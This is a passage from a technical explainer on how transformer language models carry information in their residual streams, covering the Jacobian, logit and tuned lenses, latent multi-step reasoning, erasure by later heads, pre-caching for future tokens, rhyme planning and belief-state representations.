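At the city's position the next word is "is", so the prediction there needs no information about Texas. Yet the Jacobian lens, which uses a vector's average effect on the final layer, ranked the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. For about fifteen layers, the vector held the state in a form that the unembedding does not decode.

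To test whether the model uses this content, the researchers removed the part of the city's vector along the old state's direction and added four times that amount along another state's direction. The model then named the new state's capital for 92% of 40 city pairs when the directions came from the Jacobian lens, but for only 38% when they were rows of the unembedding matrix. Random edits never worked. Later layers evidently read the state largely from directions other than those the unembedding uses to score its name.

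From layer 23, the state was also readable at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The same edit there gave the new capital for at most 8% of pairs. In the Dallas example, it made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's position and doesn't use the copy at the last position. This is plausible because the capital seems to arrive at the last position at about the same depth as the state. When they copied whole vectors from a run about Oakland, copying the city's vector changed the answer up to layer 24, and copying the last position's vector changed it from layer 25 on. However, the edit might have missed whatever form of the state later layers read at the last position.

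For cities outside the US, the lens could read the capital no later than the country in 77% of cases, which suggested a memorised shortcut from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's position changed the answer to the new country's capital for 98% of pairs. Either the model normally uses the country, or an edit this strong makes it take a route it otherwise wouldn't.

### When the first step comes too late

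A model has a fixed number of layers, so when a query takes two steps, the first has to finish early enough to leave layers for the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six models with queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first step gives John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and the second gives the answer, Yoko Ono. Earlier work, including a study by Yang and colleagues, had found evidence that models take such steps internally, but had not traced the information across layers and positions. To exclude shortcuts, Biran and colleagues dropped queries that a model could still answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of".

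The study read the vectors with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into an unrelated prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and lets the model continue writing. If the text then describes John Lennon, the vector probably represented him. Patchscopes could read the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" in 46–75% of correctly answered queries, mostly in early layers, where the entity was not among the logit lens's top words. Patchscopes has an advantage over the logit lens here because the model's own layers process the inserted vector and may complete the first step themselves.

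The researchers then looked at queries that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the remaining layers again. This method, called back-patching, gives the model more layers to work with. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable and the share of wrong answers that back-patching at the last position could correct.

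| Model (layers) | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

The layer numbers support the explanation only moderately. In four models, the bridge entity appeared later when the answer was wrong, by a relatively wide margin in two of them. In two other models, it appeared slightly earlier. The last column is an upper limit, because a query counts as correctable if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A 40-layer model offers up to 780 pairs, so some successes may be luck. Still, back-patching works only if early layers can use vectors from later ones. In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful patches at the last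 position mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones, which is further evidence that the layers do not use unrelated bases.

*Back Attention* (2025) describes a related failure. In some wrong answers, attention fetched the bridge entity only at layer 28, leaving layers 28–31 to find the answer. The fetched information also raised the bridge entity's own score, and the model gave that entity as its answer. Most of Gemma's errors in the capital questions were of this kind, such as answering "Florida" when asked about Tampa. An intermediate result that the unembedding can read may therefore be output as the answer if the second step is weak.

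Models trained specifically on such questions show the order of steps more clearly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used questions with up to four steps, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of" someone. The vectors at the last position contained every bridge entity. Interventions showed that the output relied on these entities, with later steps in deeper layers. These intermediate results serve later layers at the same position, as in Model A. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar order with two steps. The bridge entity had a high probability at the first relation word by layer 5, and the answer's probability began to rise at the second relation word after that layer.

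In ordinary models, the order may reverse when questions have more steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps. On two-step questions in Llama, the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's position at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last position at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer became readable first, at layer 4.2, and the bridge entity at layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that shallow layers recall many related facts at once and attention in deeper layers selects the relevant one.

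A model may not use an answer that can be read from its vectors, as Gemma's unused copy of the state shows. When Liu and colleagues corrupted shallow vectors at the last few positions, GPT-J's probability for the correct answer fell considerably, and more so on questions with more steps. In Llama, this had much less effect than corrupting the subject's position. The early answer in Llama, the stronger model, may therefore be little more than a guess, while the final answer still depends mostly on what the model works out from the subject. When the models got a question wrong despite knowing each fact, the later entities were also harder to read in shallow layers. Liu and colleagues cite *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) for the same limitation, that a model may fail to recall a fact in a combined question that it can recall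 alone.

### English words in the middle layers

The unembedding can clearly decode intermediate content into a token that the model will not output. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models tasks with an obvious one-word answer in another language. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives "fleur", so the correct next token is 花 ("flower").

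They applied the logit lens at the last position and recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent. In the 70B model, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 of the 80 layers, where the lens output was almost uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. The English word then dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word in the last ten layers. French, German and Russian gave similar results, as did initial tests on Mistral-7B. English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%.

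Wendler and colleagues think the middle vectors represent concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They prefer this explanation to the more obvious one, that the model translates into English, solves the task there and translates the answer back. To see how theirs could work, let a vector's first number stand for the concept of a flower and its second for Chinese as the target language. Suppose the unembedding row for "flower" is (3, 0) and the row for 花 is (2, 2). The vector (2, 0) scores 6 for "flower" and 4 for 花, so with only these two tokens the lens gives English 88%. If a later layer adds (0, 2), the scores become 6 and 8, and the lens gives Chinese 88%, although the concept has not changed and no layer has translated a word.

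To measure how much of a vector concerns the output, the researchers took the average squared cosine between the vector and the unembedding's rows, divided it by the same average among the rows themselves, and took the square root. A vector that resembles a typical row scores about 1. In the 70B model, this "token energy" stayed near 0.2 until layer 70 and rose to about 0.3 as the Chinese word replaced the English one in the lens's output. So while the lens assigned high probability to the English word, most of the vector pointed in directions that have little effect on any token's score. This fits the concept explanation but doesn't rule out translation, since the vector could hold an English word along with a great deal of other information.

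Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would have been trained to map the English-looking vectors to the final Chinese prediction, hiding the effect.

Their experiments only read vectors, whereas Lindsey and colleagues later edited features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that most of the important features midway through its computation were the same in all three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing early features that identify the language changed only the language of the answer.

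Most of the features in the middle of the French and Chinese runs were multilingual, which suggests that the model was using shared concepts rather than solving the task in English words. However, these features had stronger direct connections to English outputs, while other languages relied more on features that promote a word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. They also cite work by Schut and colleagues that found a stronger preference for English representations, so the role of English may differ between models or tasks.

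A late layer can replace "flower" with 花 by raising the Chinese word's score, as in the example, or by lowering the English word's score, which would require removing something from the sum.

### How a layer can erase

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some parts of a model regularly cancel what earlier layers wrote, to free the stream's limited dimensions for new content. They called this "memory management" and pointed out two patterns in the weights that might be evidence of it.

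If an MLP neuron's output weights point opposite to its input weights (a cosine of −1), the neuron reduces whatever activated it, and at the right strength removes it completely. In Model B, the neuron in layer 2 reads the first number and writes (−4, 3, 0, 0). Its cosine is −0.8 rather than −1 because it also writes something new to the second number.

Attention heads can do the same when they attend mainly to their own position. A head then multiplies the current vector by its value and output matrices, W_O W_V. If this product turns some direction u into −u (an eigenvalue of −1), the head's output cancels everything along u. An eigenvalue of −0.5 would remove half. With normalisation, however, the head's input is the vector divided by its scale σ, so complete removal needs an eigenvalue of −σ. Because the weights are fixed while σ varies, the head will remove too much on some inputs and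 too little on others.

Elhage and colleagues had seen both patterns but offered them only as hints that information was being deleted. They also noted that these neurons and heads might delete information only in certain contexts.

Janiak and colleagues found a concrete case in the four-layer model mentioned earlier. To track whether a contribution b is still present in a later vector a, they used the projection ratio

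PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

which is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the attention part of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction. Together they removed a median of 91% of the early head's output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so they sometimes overshot.

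The six later heads could write in the opposite direction for unrelated reasons, so the researchers tested whether the removal depended on the early head's output. They subtracted that output from the input to the six heads' value matrices but left it in the stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal happens because the later heads read what the early head wrote.

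It is less clear what the model gains. Under Janiak and colleagues' definition, other components use the content before a later one erases it. Their experiments show that content is written and later erased, but they don't identify a component that uses it in between. The projection ratio also can't distinguish deleting information from moving it to a new direction, as in a change of basis. Both remove the information from the old direction, so the ratio falls in either case.

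### Why attribution misleads after erasure

Suppose the early head adds 2 to the margin between "bottom" and "top" in the cupboard sentence, and later heads remove 90% of what it wrote. Direct logit attribution gives the early head a score of +2 and divides −1.8 among the later heads. These scores correctly break down the final sum, but the +2 overstates the early head's importance tenfold. If that head had written nothing, the later heads would have had nothing to remove, and the margin would have been only 0.2 lower.

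In general, if later layers remove a fraction ρ of a contribution and do nothing else with it, then

total effect = (1 − ρ) × direct effect

The later heads' scores are equally misleading. The heads appear to suppress "bottom", but they may only be removing a direction that happens to overlap with that word's row of the unembedding.

Janiak and colleagues measured this overlap on 30 samples of training text, using the model's top two predictions at every position. They counted only the part of the later heads' output that depended on reading the early head's output. The two sets of attribution scores had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect. This is less than the 91% they removed along the early head's own direction, perhaps because their output contains other content that affects the logits.

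To build the cupboard example and three others, the researchers looked for tokens whose unembedding rows align with the early head's usual output. They found "bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore, and wrote a sentence that each token would naturally continue, such as "I went to university at Michigan" for "State". The other three sentences gave the same result as the cupboard one.

Unrelated input barely changes the scores, which suggests that the head writes almost the same thing whatever the text is, at least along these tokens' directions. If so, the later heads are largely removing a constant offset that carries no information about the sentence. This also explains why Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attribution scores over prompts with different correct answers. A constant vector raises the correct token in some prompts and lowers it in others, so its apparent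 effect tends to average out.

Janiak and colleagues first demonstrated erasure for one head in a four-layer model. That one case cannot show how common erasure is, and they call for tests in other models. Larger models certainly remove some content. LLaMA 2 13B, for example, removes its long sink vector only after using it, so the vector is a better example than that head of content that a model stores, uses and then deletes.

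## Information written for later token positions

In the two-step questions about capitals, Gemma-3-4B-it held the state at the city's position, although the next word was only "is". The model needed the state for a prediction several tokens later. Training reinforces such information, even though the loss at each position measures only the prediction of the next token.

### Why the loss rewards it

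Write h_(ℓ,t) for the residual stream vector after layer ℓ at position t, and loss_j for the loss at position j. The gradient of the total loss with respect to this vector is

∂loss_t/∂h_(ℓ,t) + Σ_(j>t) ∂loss_j/∂h_(ℓ,t)

The first term measures how the vector affects the prediction at its own position. The sum measures how the vector affects later predictions. The sum is usually not zero, because heads at later positions compute keys and values from the vector at t. It leaves out earlier positions because heads can't attend to later tokens. If a change to the vector improves a prediction forty tokens later without affecting the one at t, training favours that change.

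This stops at the last layer. The heads in layer ℓ read the vectors that layer ℓ−1 left behind, so the heads in the last layer, L, read h_(L−1,t), and no head anywhere reads h_(L,t). For ℓ = L, every term with j > t is therefore zero, and whatever the last layer adds at a position can only affect the prediction at that position. The layers just before it are nearly as restricted. In a 32-layer model, heads in two later layers can read what layer 30 writes, and heads in only one can read what layer 31 writes. (When a model generates text, its last vector does influence later positions, but only through the choice of the next token. In ordinary training the text supplies that token, so even this path is missing.)

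Content for later positions can disturb the prediction at position t, so training can favor keeping it in directions to which the unembedding gives little weight, or removing it in a late layer. LLaMA 2 13B does both with its attention sink, and the dark content that Qwen3-8B needs for copying may be another case.

### A record of the previous token

The best-understood example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer transformers without MLPs. The circuit continues sequences that have appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has appeared once and "D" comes up again later, the circuit predicts "urs".

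A head in the first layer attends mainly to the previous token. At the first "urs", it fetches the vector for "D", multiplies it by its value and output matrices, and adds the result to the stream. If e(x) is the embedding of token x and M is the product of the two matrices, the vector at "urs" is now

e(urs) + M e(D)

leaving out normalisation and the other heads. The second term is a record that the token before this one was "D".

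A head in the second layer, the induction head, uses the record when the model reaches the second "D". Its query comes from the current token, and its key at each earlier position comes from the record there. The attention score for "urs" therefore includes the term

(W_Q e(D)) · (W_K M e(D))

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Training has arranged these matrices so that the term is large when the two tokens are the same. The head thus attends to the token that followed "D" last time. Its value matrix reads the other part of that vector, e(urs), and its output matrix writes it in a form that raises the logit of "urs".

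The circuit needs two layers because the record must be in place before the second head can use it. A model with only one attention layer can learn that certain tokens tend to follow others, but it cannot look up how a token was used earlier in the current text. Elhage and colleagues tested the induction heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. When there is no match, a head attends to the first token.

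In a random sequence, the record of "D" doesn't help predict the next token at the position where it is stored. It is useful only at a later position, and only if the sequence repeats. Direct logit attribution at the second "D" would attribute the prediction of "urs" to the induction head and omit the first head's record, because that record is part of the sum at another position. Elhage and colleagues prefer the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because they believe the stream often has subspaces reserved for information about tokens other than the present one.

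In ordinary text, it is less clear that the record of the previous token exists for later use. After "D" and "urs", the next token is very likely "ley", and a model needs information about the "D" to predict it confidently. The record might therefore exist because it helps predict the next token, and the induction head might just use it as well.

### Later tokens in a single vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single vector in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, the model predicts "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the vector at "in" might also contain information about "York" and "City".

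The researchers tried several methods. In one, they trained a linear map from the vector to the model's predictions one, two or three tokens further on. In another, as in Patchscopes, they inserted the vector into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something. In the most successful version, they replaced the words of this prompt with ten vectors trained to make the model's continuation match the original one.

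With the trained prompt, the vector predicted the token after the next with more than 48% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that uses only the frequencies of token pairs. Linear maps at layer 14 reached about 25%. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Multi-token names were no easier to predict than other text.

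Accuracy for the token two positions ahead peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. This is roughly what one would expect from the limit on the last layer, and it agrees with Lombardo and colleagues' finding that the last fifth of the layers puts the next token into a form the unembedding can read.

The 48% figure probably overstates how much information the vector holds. The trained-prompt method also feeds the model the tokens in between, so "New" is already in the input when the model predicts "York". The test set included only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, and such text is easier to predict than average. More fundamentally, the experiment cannot show why the information is there. Predicting "New" already requires the information that the arena is in New York, which is enough to predict "York" as well.

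### Preparation and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, try to distinguish these explanations. In "pre-caching", a model computes features at one position because they will help at later ones, even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction. The alternative, "breadcrumbs", is that the features most useful for the current prediction also happen to be the most useful later, so later positions can use them even though no training signal from those positions put them there.

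Their test removes that signal through what they call myopic training. Later positions still attend to earlier vectors, and the key and value matrices still learn from the result, but the gradient stops before it reaches the earlier vectors. In the formula above, this deletes every term with j > t. The model can then still use breadcrumbs, but training no longer rewards pre-caching. The myopia gap, the amount by which this model's loss exceeds an ordinary model's, measures how much pre-caching helps.

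Wu and colleagues first built a task that strongly favours pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When the switch is 0, it has to output x_n. When it is 1, it has to output

sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + ... + sin(10x_(n−10))

To output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers, a two-layer transformer can efficiently compute sin(10x_n) at every position in its first layer, then add up the ten earlier values with its second layer's attention. The sine computed at each position is used only for the outputs at later positions. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance must gather the ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in its last MLP, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

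The table shows the losses, divided by p to make them comparable. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26. The second column, calculated from p, gives the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine.

| Switch probability p | Sine never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
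| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The model with ordinary training solved the task almost perfectly, even when nine out of ten sines would go unused. The model with myopic training did barely better than always predicting zero, and it did no better at p = 1.

Linear probes confirmed the method. After the first layer, the vector at each position contained the sine of its own number but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it contained the sines of the ten earlier numbers. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. The final vector still contained the current number's sine from the first layer, and only the output step discarded it. This trained network shows Model A's pattern, but it is an easy case because the output is a single number, so the output matrix can ignore all but one of the stream's 128 dimensions.

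For language, the researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The cross-entropy was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not see earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the improvement that comes from seeing earlier tokens, even though its training gave earlier positions no signal to prepare information for later ones. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and worse as the context grew.

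The gap could be small even if an ordinary model uses much of its capacity for pre-caching, because better predictions of later tokens could roughly offset worse predictions of the current one. To check this, the researchers trained another model that took all its earlier vectors from the finished ordinary model, so that all its capacity could be used for the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so pre-caching apparently makes the ordinary model's current predictions only slightly worse.

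Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways. From 70 million parameters upwards, larger models lost more from myopic training. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, and that pre-caching is no longer negligible in larger ones. I expect the loss from myopic training to be greater in current models.

The passages were only 64 tokens long, so there were few later positions to store information for. The Pythia models had already learned whatever pre-caching they do before the myopic fine-tuning began.

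Multiplication gives a larger effect. The researchers padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of five or ten digits. Predicting the next filler zero takes no work, so any useful computation at those positions must be for later positions. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, an ordinary model with the longer padding was right 99% of the time. The myopic model was right 39% of the time with the shorter padding and only 5% with the longer, perhaps because the extra zeros made it harder for attention to find the right digits.

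### A third source, shared weights

Even when the gradient from later positions is blocked, a vector can still acquire content that its own prediction doesn't need, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If a feature helps at position 50, training strengthens the weights that compute it, and those weights then compute it at position 10 too, whether or not it is useful there.

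In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split the training gradient into three parts that add up exactly to the full gradient. For a given vector, the first part comes from the prediction at the same position and passes through the vector. The second part, the pre-caching signal, also passes through the vector but comes from predictions at later positions. The third part bypasses the vector and can affect it only because positions share weights.

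They tested the split on a task much like induction. The first half of each sequence is random tokens, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first. A two-layer model can solve this if its first layer marks every position right after an "A" and its second layer attends to the marked positions. In the first half, the marks can't help predict the next token because it is random.

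Models with myopic training never learned the task. This settles the doubt about the induction circuit in at least one case, because the record of the previous token formed a working circuit only when the training signal from later positions could reach earlier ones. The researchers also trained models with separate weights for the two halves. Probes recovered the marks least reliably when a model had neither the later signal nor shared weights, and restoring either one made recovery more reliable.

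Weight sharing also complicates the interpretation of Wu and colleagues' language results. The myopic GPT-2 used the same weights at every position, so training could have learned to produce breadcrumbs because they helped predict the next token at enough positions, even if they didn't help at the particular position where they appeared.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model prepares for tokens further ahead, because the last word of a line limits what the earlier words can be. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word without much forethought.

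*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises what Lindsey and colleagues found when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, some of the active features stood for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with other rhymes such as "habit" much more often, and the words before the rhyme changed as well, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they switched on features for "green", which doesn't rhyme, Claude could end the line with "green".

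Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce them. They used a simpler method to test 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average vector at the end of lines with one rhyme from the average for another rhyme, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They then let the model write the second line.

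In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as unaltered models rhyme correctly. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The change of rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. The vector at "wing" presumably records how the word sounds, and a model could look this up at the end of the next line without having prepared anything. Altering the record would then still change the rhyme. The words in between provide a better test, so the researchers took only the second line, removed its last word and asked the model to fill it in. Without the first line, there was no rhyme to match, yet all 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance,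 which suggests that the earlier words in the second line had led up to it.

The Claude result is better evidence that the model chose a specific word, because suppressing "rabbit" changed the line but not the sound it had to match. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it".

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions. Adding a vector at the question mark changed the noun in the answer and affected the words before it, including the choice between "a" and "an". None of these experiments shows whether later positions supplied the training signal. Breadcrumbs are a possible explanation here too, since a planned rhyme somewhat influences the first word of the line.

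### Different states with the same next token

A vector may also need to keep a distinction that makes no difference to the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* using hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

One example process repeats a pattern of three tokens, first 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who sees only the tokens has to work out where in the pattern the process is. After "01", the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", the 0 was either the random bit, in which case the next token is 0, or the start of the pattern, in which case the next token is 1. These cases are equally likely, so the best prediction for the next token is the same after "01" and "10". The predictions for the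 token after that can differ. If the next token is 0, the sequence "010" must be followed by 0, and "100" must be followed by 1.

The observer's knowledge at any moment is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, called a belief state. Write it as a row vector η, and let the matrix T(x) hold the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other one. After seeing x, the new belief is

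η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of x. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, on tokens from such processes, without showing them the hidden states. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief for each input. For a process called Mess3, with three states and three tokens, the correct beliefs form a fractal in the triangle, and the map reproduced it from the final vectors. It still did so when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point in the centre.

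With Mess3's transition matrices, the three next-token probabilities fully determine the belief, so every final vector that gives the right prediction already contains the belief. The stream therefore doesn't need to hold anything beyond the prediction. The interesting result is that a linear map can read out the belief.

The second process, RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It is a better test because many of its 36 distinct belief states give the same next-token probabilities. If the stream held only predictions, the transformer would represent those states identically. Instead, the distances between its representations of every pair of states closely followed the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). They followed the differences between next-token probabilities much less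 well, with an R² of 0.31.

This result appeared only when the map could read all the layers' vectors at once. The final layer alone represented the beliefs poorly, which is consistent with the limit on the last layer, because a distinction that doesn't affect the next token has no use there. Since the residual stream is a sum, subtracting each layer's vector from the next gives the separate contributions, so the map could use something one layer wrote even if a later contribution cancelled it. The map also had several times as many numbers to work with than it would with one layer, which makes a good fit easier.

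The theory explains less about transformers than about recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries a single vector from one token to the next and has no other access to the past, so that vector must keep every distinction that could matter later. A transformer can attend to the original tokens again and work out a distinction when it needs it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and they cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also read the vectors without editing them, so they did not test whether their models use the beliefs.

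In a larger example, researchers have trained transformers to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Early studies found that the stream holds the state of the board. Shai and colleagues point out that the board corresponds to the belief state, because it determines which moves can follow, now and later. The stream has far too few dimensions to give each possible board its own, so any such representation must be compressed. Later studies found these board representations fragile, especially for boards that allow the same next moves. Those boards correspond to beliefs with the same next-token probabilities.

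Rofin and colleagues found that probes on their own Othello model read the squares that affect the next legal moves better than the squares that don't. To find out why, they repeated the training run exactly and measured how much each part of the gradient pushed the model towards its final representation of a square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean a push towards that representation.

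| Source of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the same position | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions, through the vector | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Total | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Predicting the next move creates no clear training pressure to represent squares that don't affect it. Predictions at later positions add a little pressure, but the model represents these squares largely because it uses the same weights to represent them on other turns, when they do affect the next move. The model still learns to tell apart boards with the same legal moves, but less reliably than boards with different legal moves, because the training pressure is weaker.

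## Reading intermediate vectors by their later effects

A contribution like layer 1's in Model A affects the output only through later layers, so the logit lens cannot show it. We can instead find it by changing an intermediate vector slightly and working out which words become more likely further on. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a general readout, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Zahedi and colleagues used this lens to read the state at the city's position in Gemma-3-4B-it.

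### How the lens works

A slight increase in one number of h_(ℓ,t), the vector after layer ℓ at position t, can change the final vector at position t and every later position, because later layers compute from the changed vector and attention carries the change forward. If the increase is small enough, each number in a final vector changes in proportion to it. The Jacobian matrix, written ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(ℓ,t), contains these ratios, with one row for each number in the final vector at position t′ and one column for each number in h_(ℓ,t).

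The Jacobian differs from text to text. The lens uses its average,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(ℓ,t)

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one square matrix per layer. To read a vector, one multiplies it by the matrix and applies the model's own output step:

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The highest scores give a short list of words that the vector tends, on average, to make the model write now or later.

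Computing the matrix takes one run of the model per text, followed by one backward pass for each number in the final vector. Each backward pass starts from that number at every position at once, which adds up the effects on all later positions. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code therefore sums over later positions where the formula averages. If every pair of positions counts equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text because they act as attention sinks. For Sonnet, the derivative stops one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists.

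The connection with the logit lens follows from the sum. The final vector at position t is h_ℓ plus all later contributions, so its derivative with respect to h_ℓ is the identity matrix I plus the derivatives of those contributions. The final vectors at later positions depend on h_(ℓ,t) only through what later layers write there. In the version that sums over positions, then,

J_ℓ = I + R_ℓ

where R_ℓ is the average response of everything that later layers write, at position t and after it. Setting R_ℓ to zero gives the logit lens. The logit lens counts only direct effects, and the Jacobian lens adds a first-order estimate of the average indirect ones.

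In Model A, the vector after layer 1 is (1, 0, 3, 0), and the logit lens gives "cat" a probability of 58%. Layer 2 then copies the third number into the second. If it does this in every text, J_1 turns the vector into (1, 3, 3, 0), and the Jacobian lens gives "dog" 84%. If layer 2's neuron responds in only half of all texts, the average response is half as strong, so the vector becomes (1, 1.5, 3, 0) and "dog" gets 55%.

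Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts because they want the lens to show what a direction usually leads the model to say, rather than what it does in one text. In the Dallas question, a small push along the direction for Texas would make "Austin" more likely, because the text asks for a capital. Few other texts do, so over a thousand of them the same push should mostly make "Texas" more likely. The average settles quickly, and with as few as ten texts the lens already recovered intermediate results better than the logit lens or the tuned lens. Holding the attention weights fixed gave similar results, as did counting only effects on present tokens or only effects on future tokens.

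### Three lenses on the same vector

The tuned lens also multiplies the vector by a matrix for each layer, but it trains that matrix to match the model's final prediction. This training target matters a great deal when a model is partway through a problem, because the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer, as Gurnee and colleagues note. On one question that led through Mars to the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and word fragments such as "vah" below them. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" lower in its list at some layers.

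A comparison of the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens used six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The sets included two-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate concept higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and large for arithmetic and rhymes. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in the rhyme prompts, where the next token was a line break.

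The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. One likely reason is that the Jacobian lens, unlike the tuned lens, cannot add a constant vector. The researchers don't consider the poor predictions a defect, which is fair for a tool meant to find intermediate results, although they designed their test prompts to suit that purpose.

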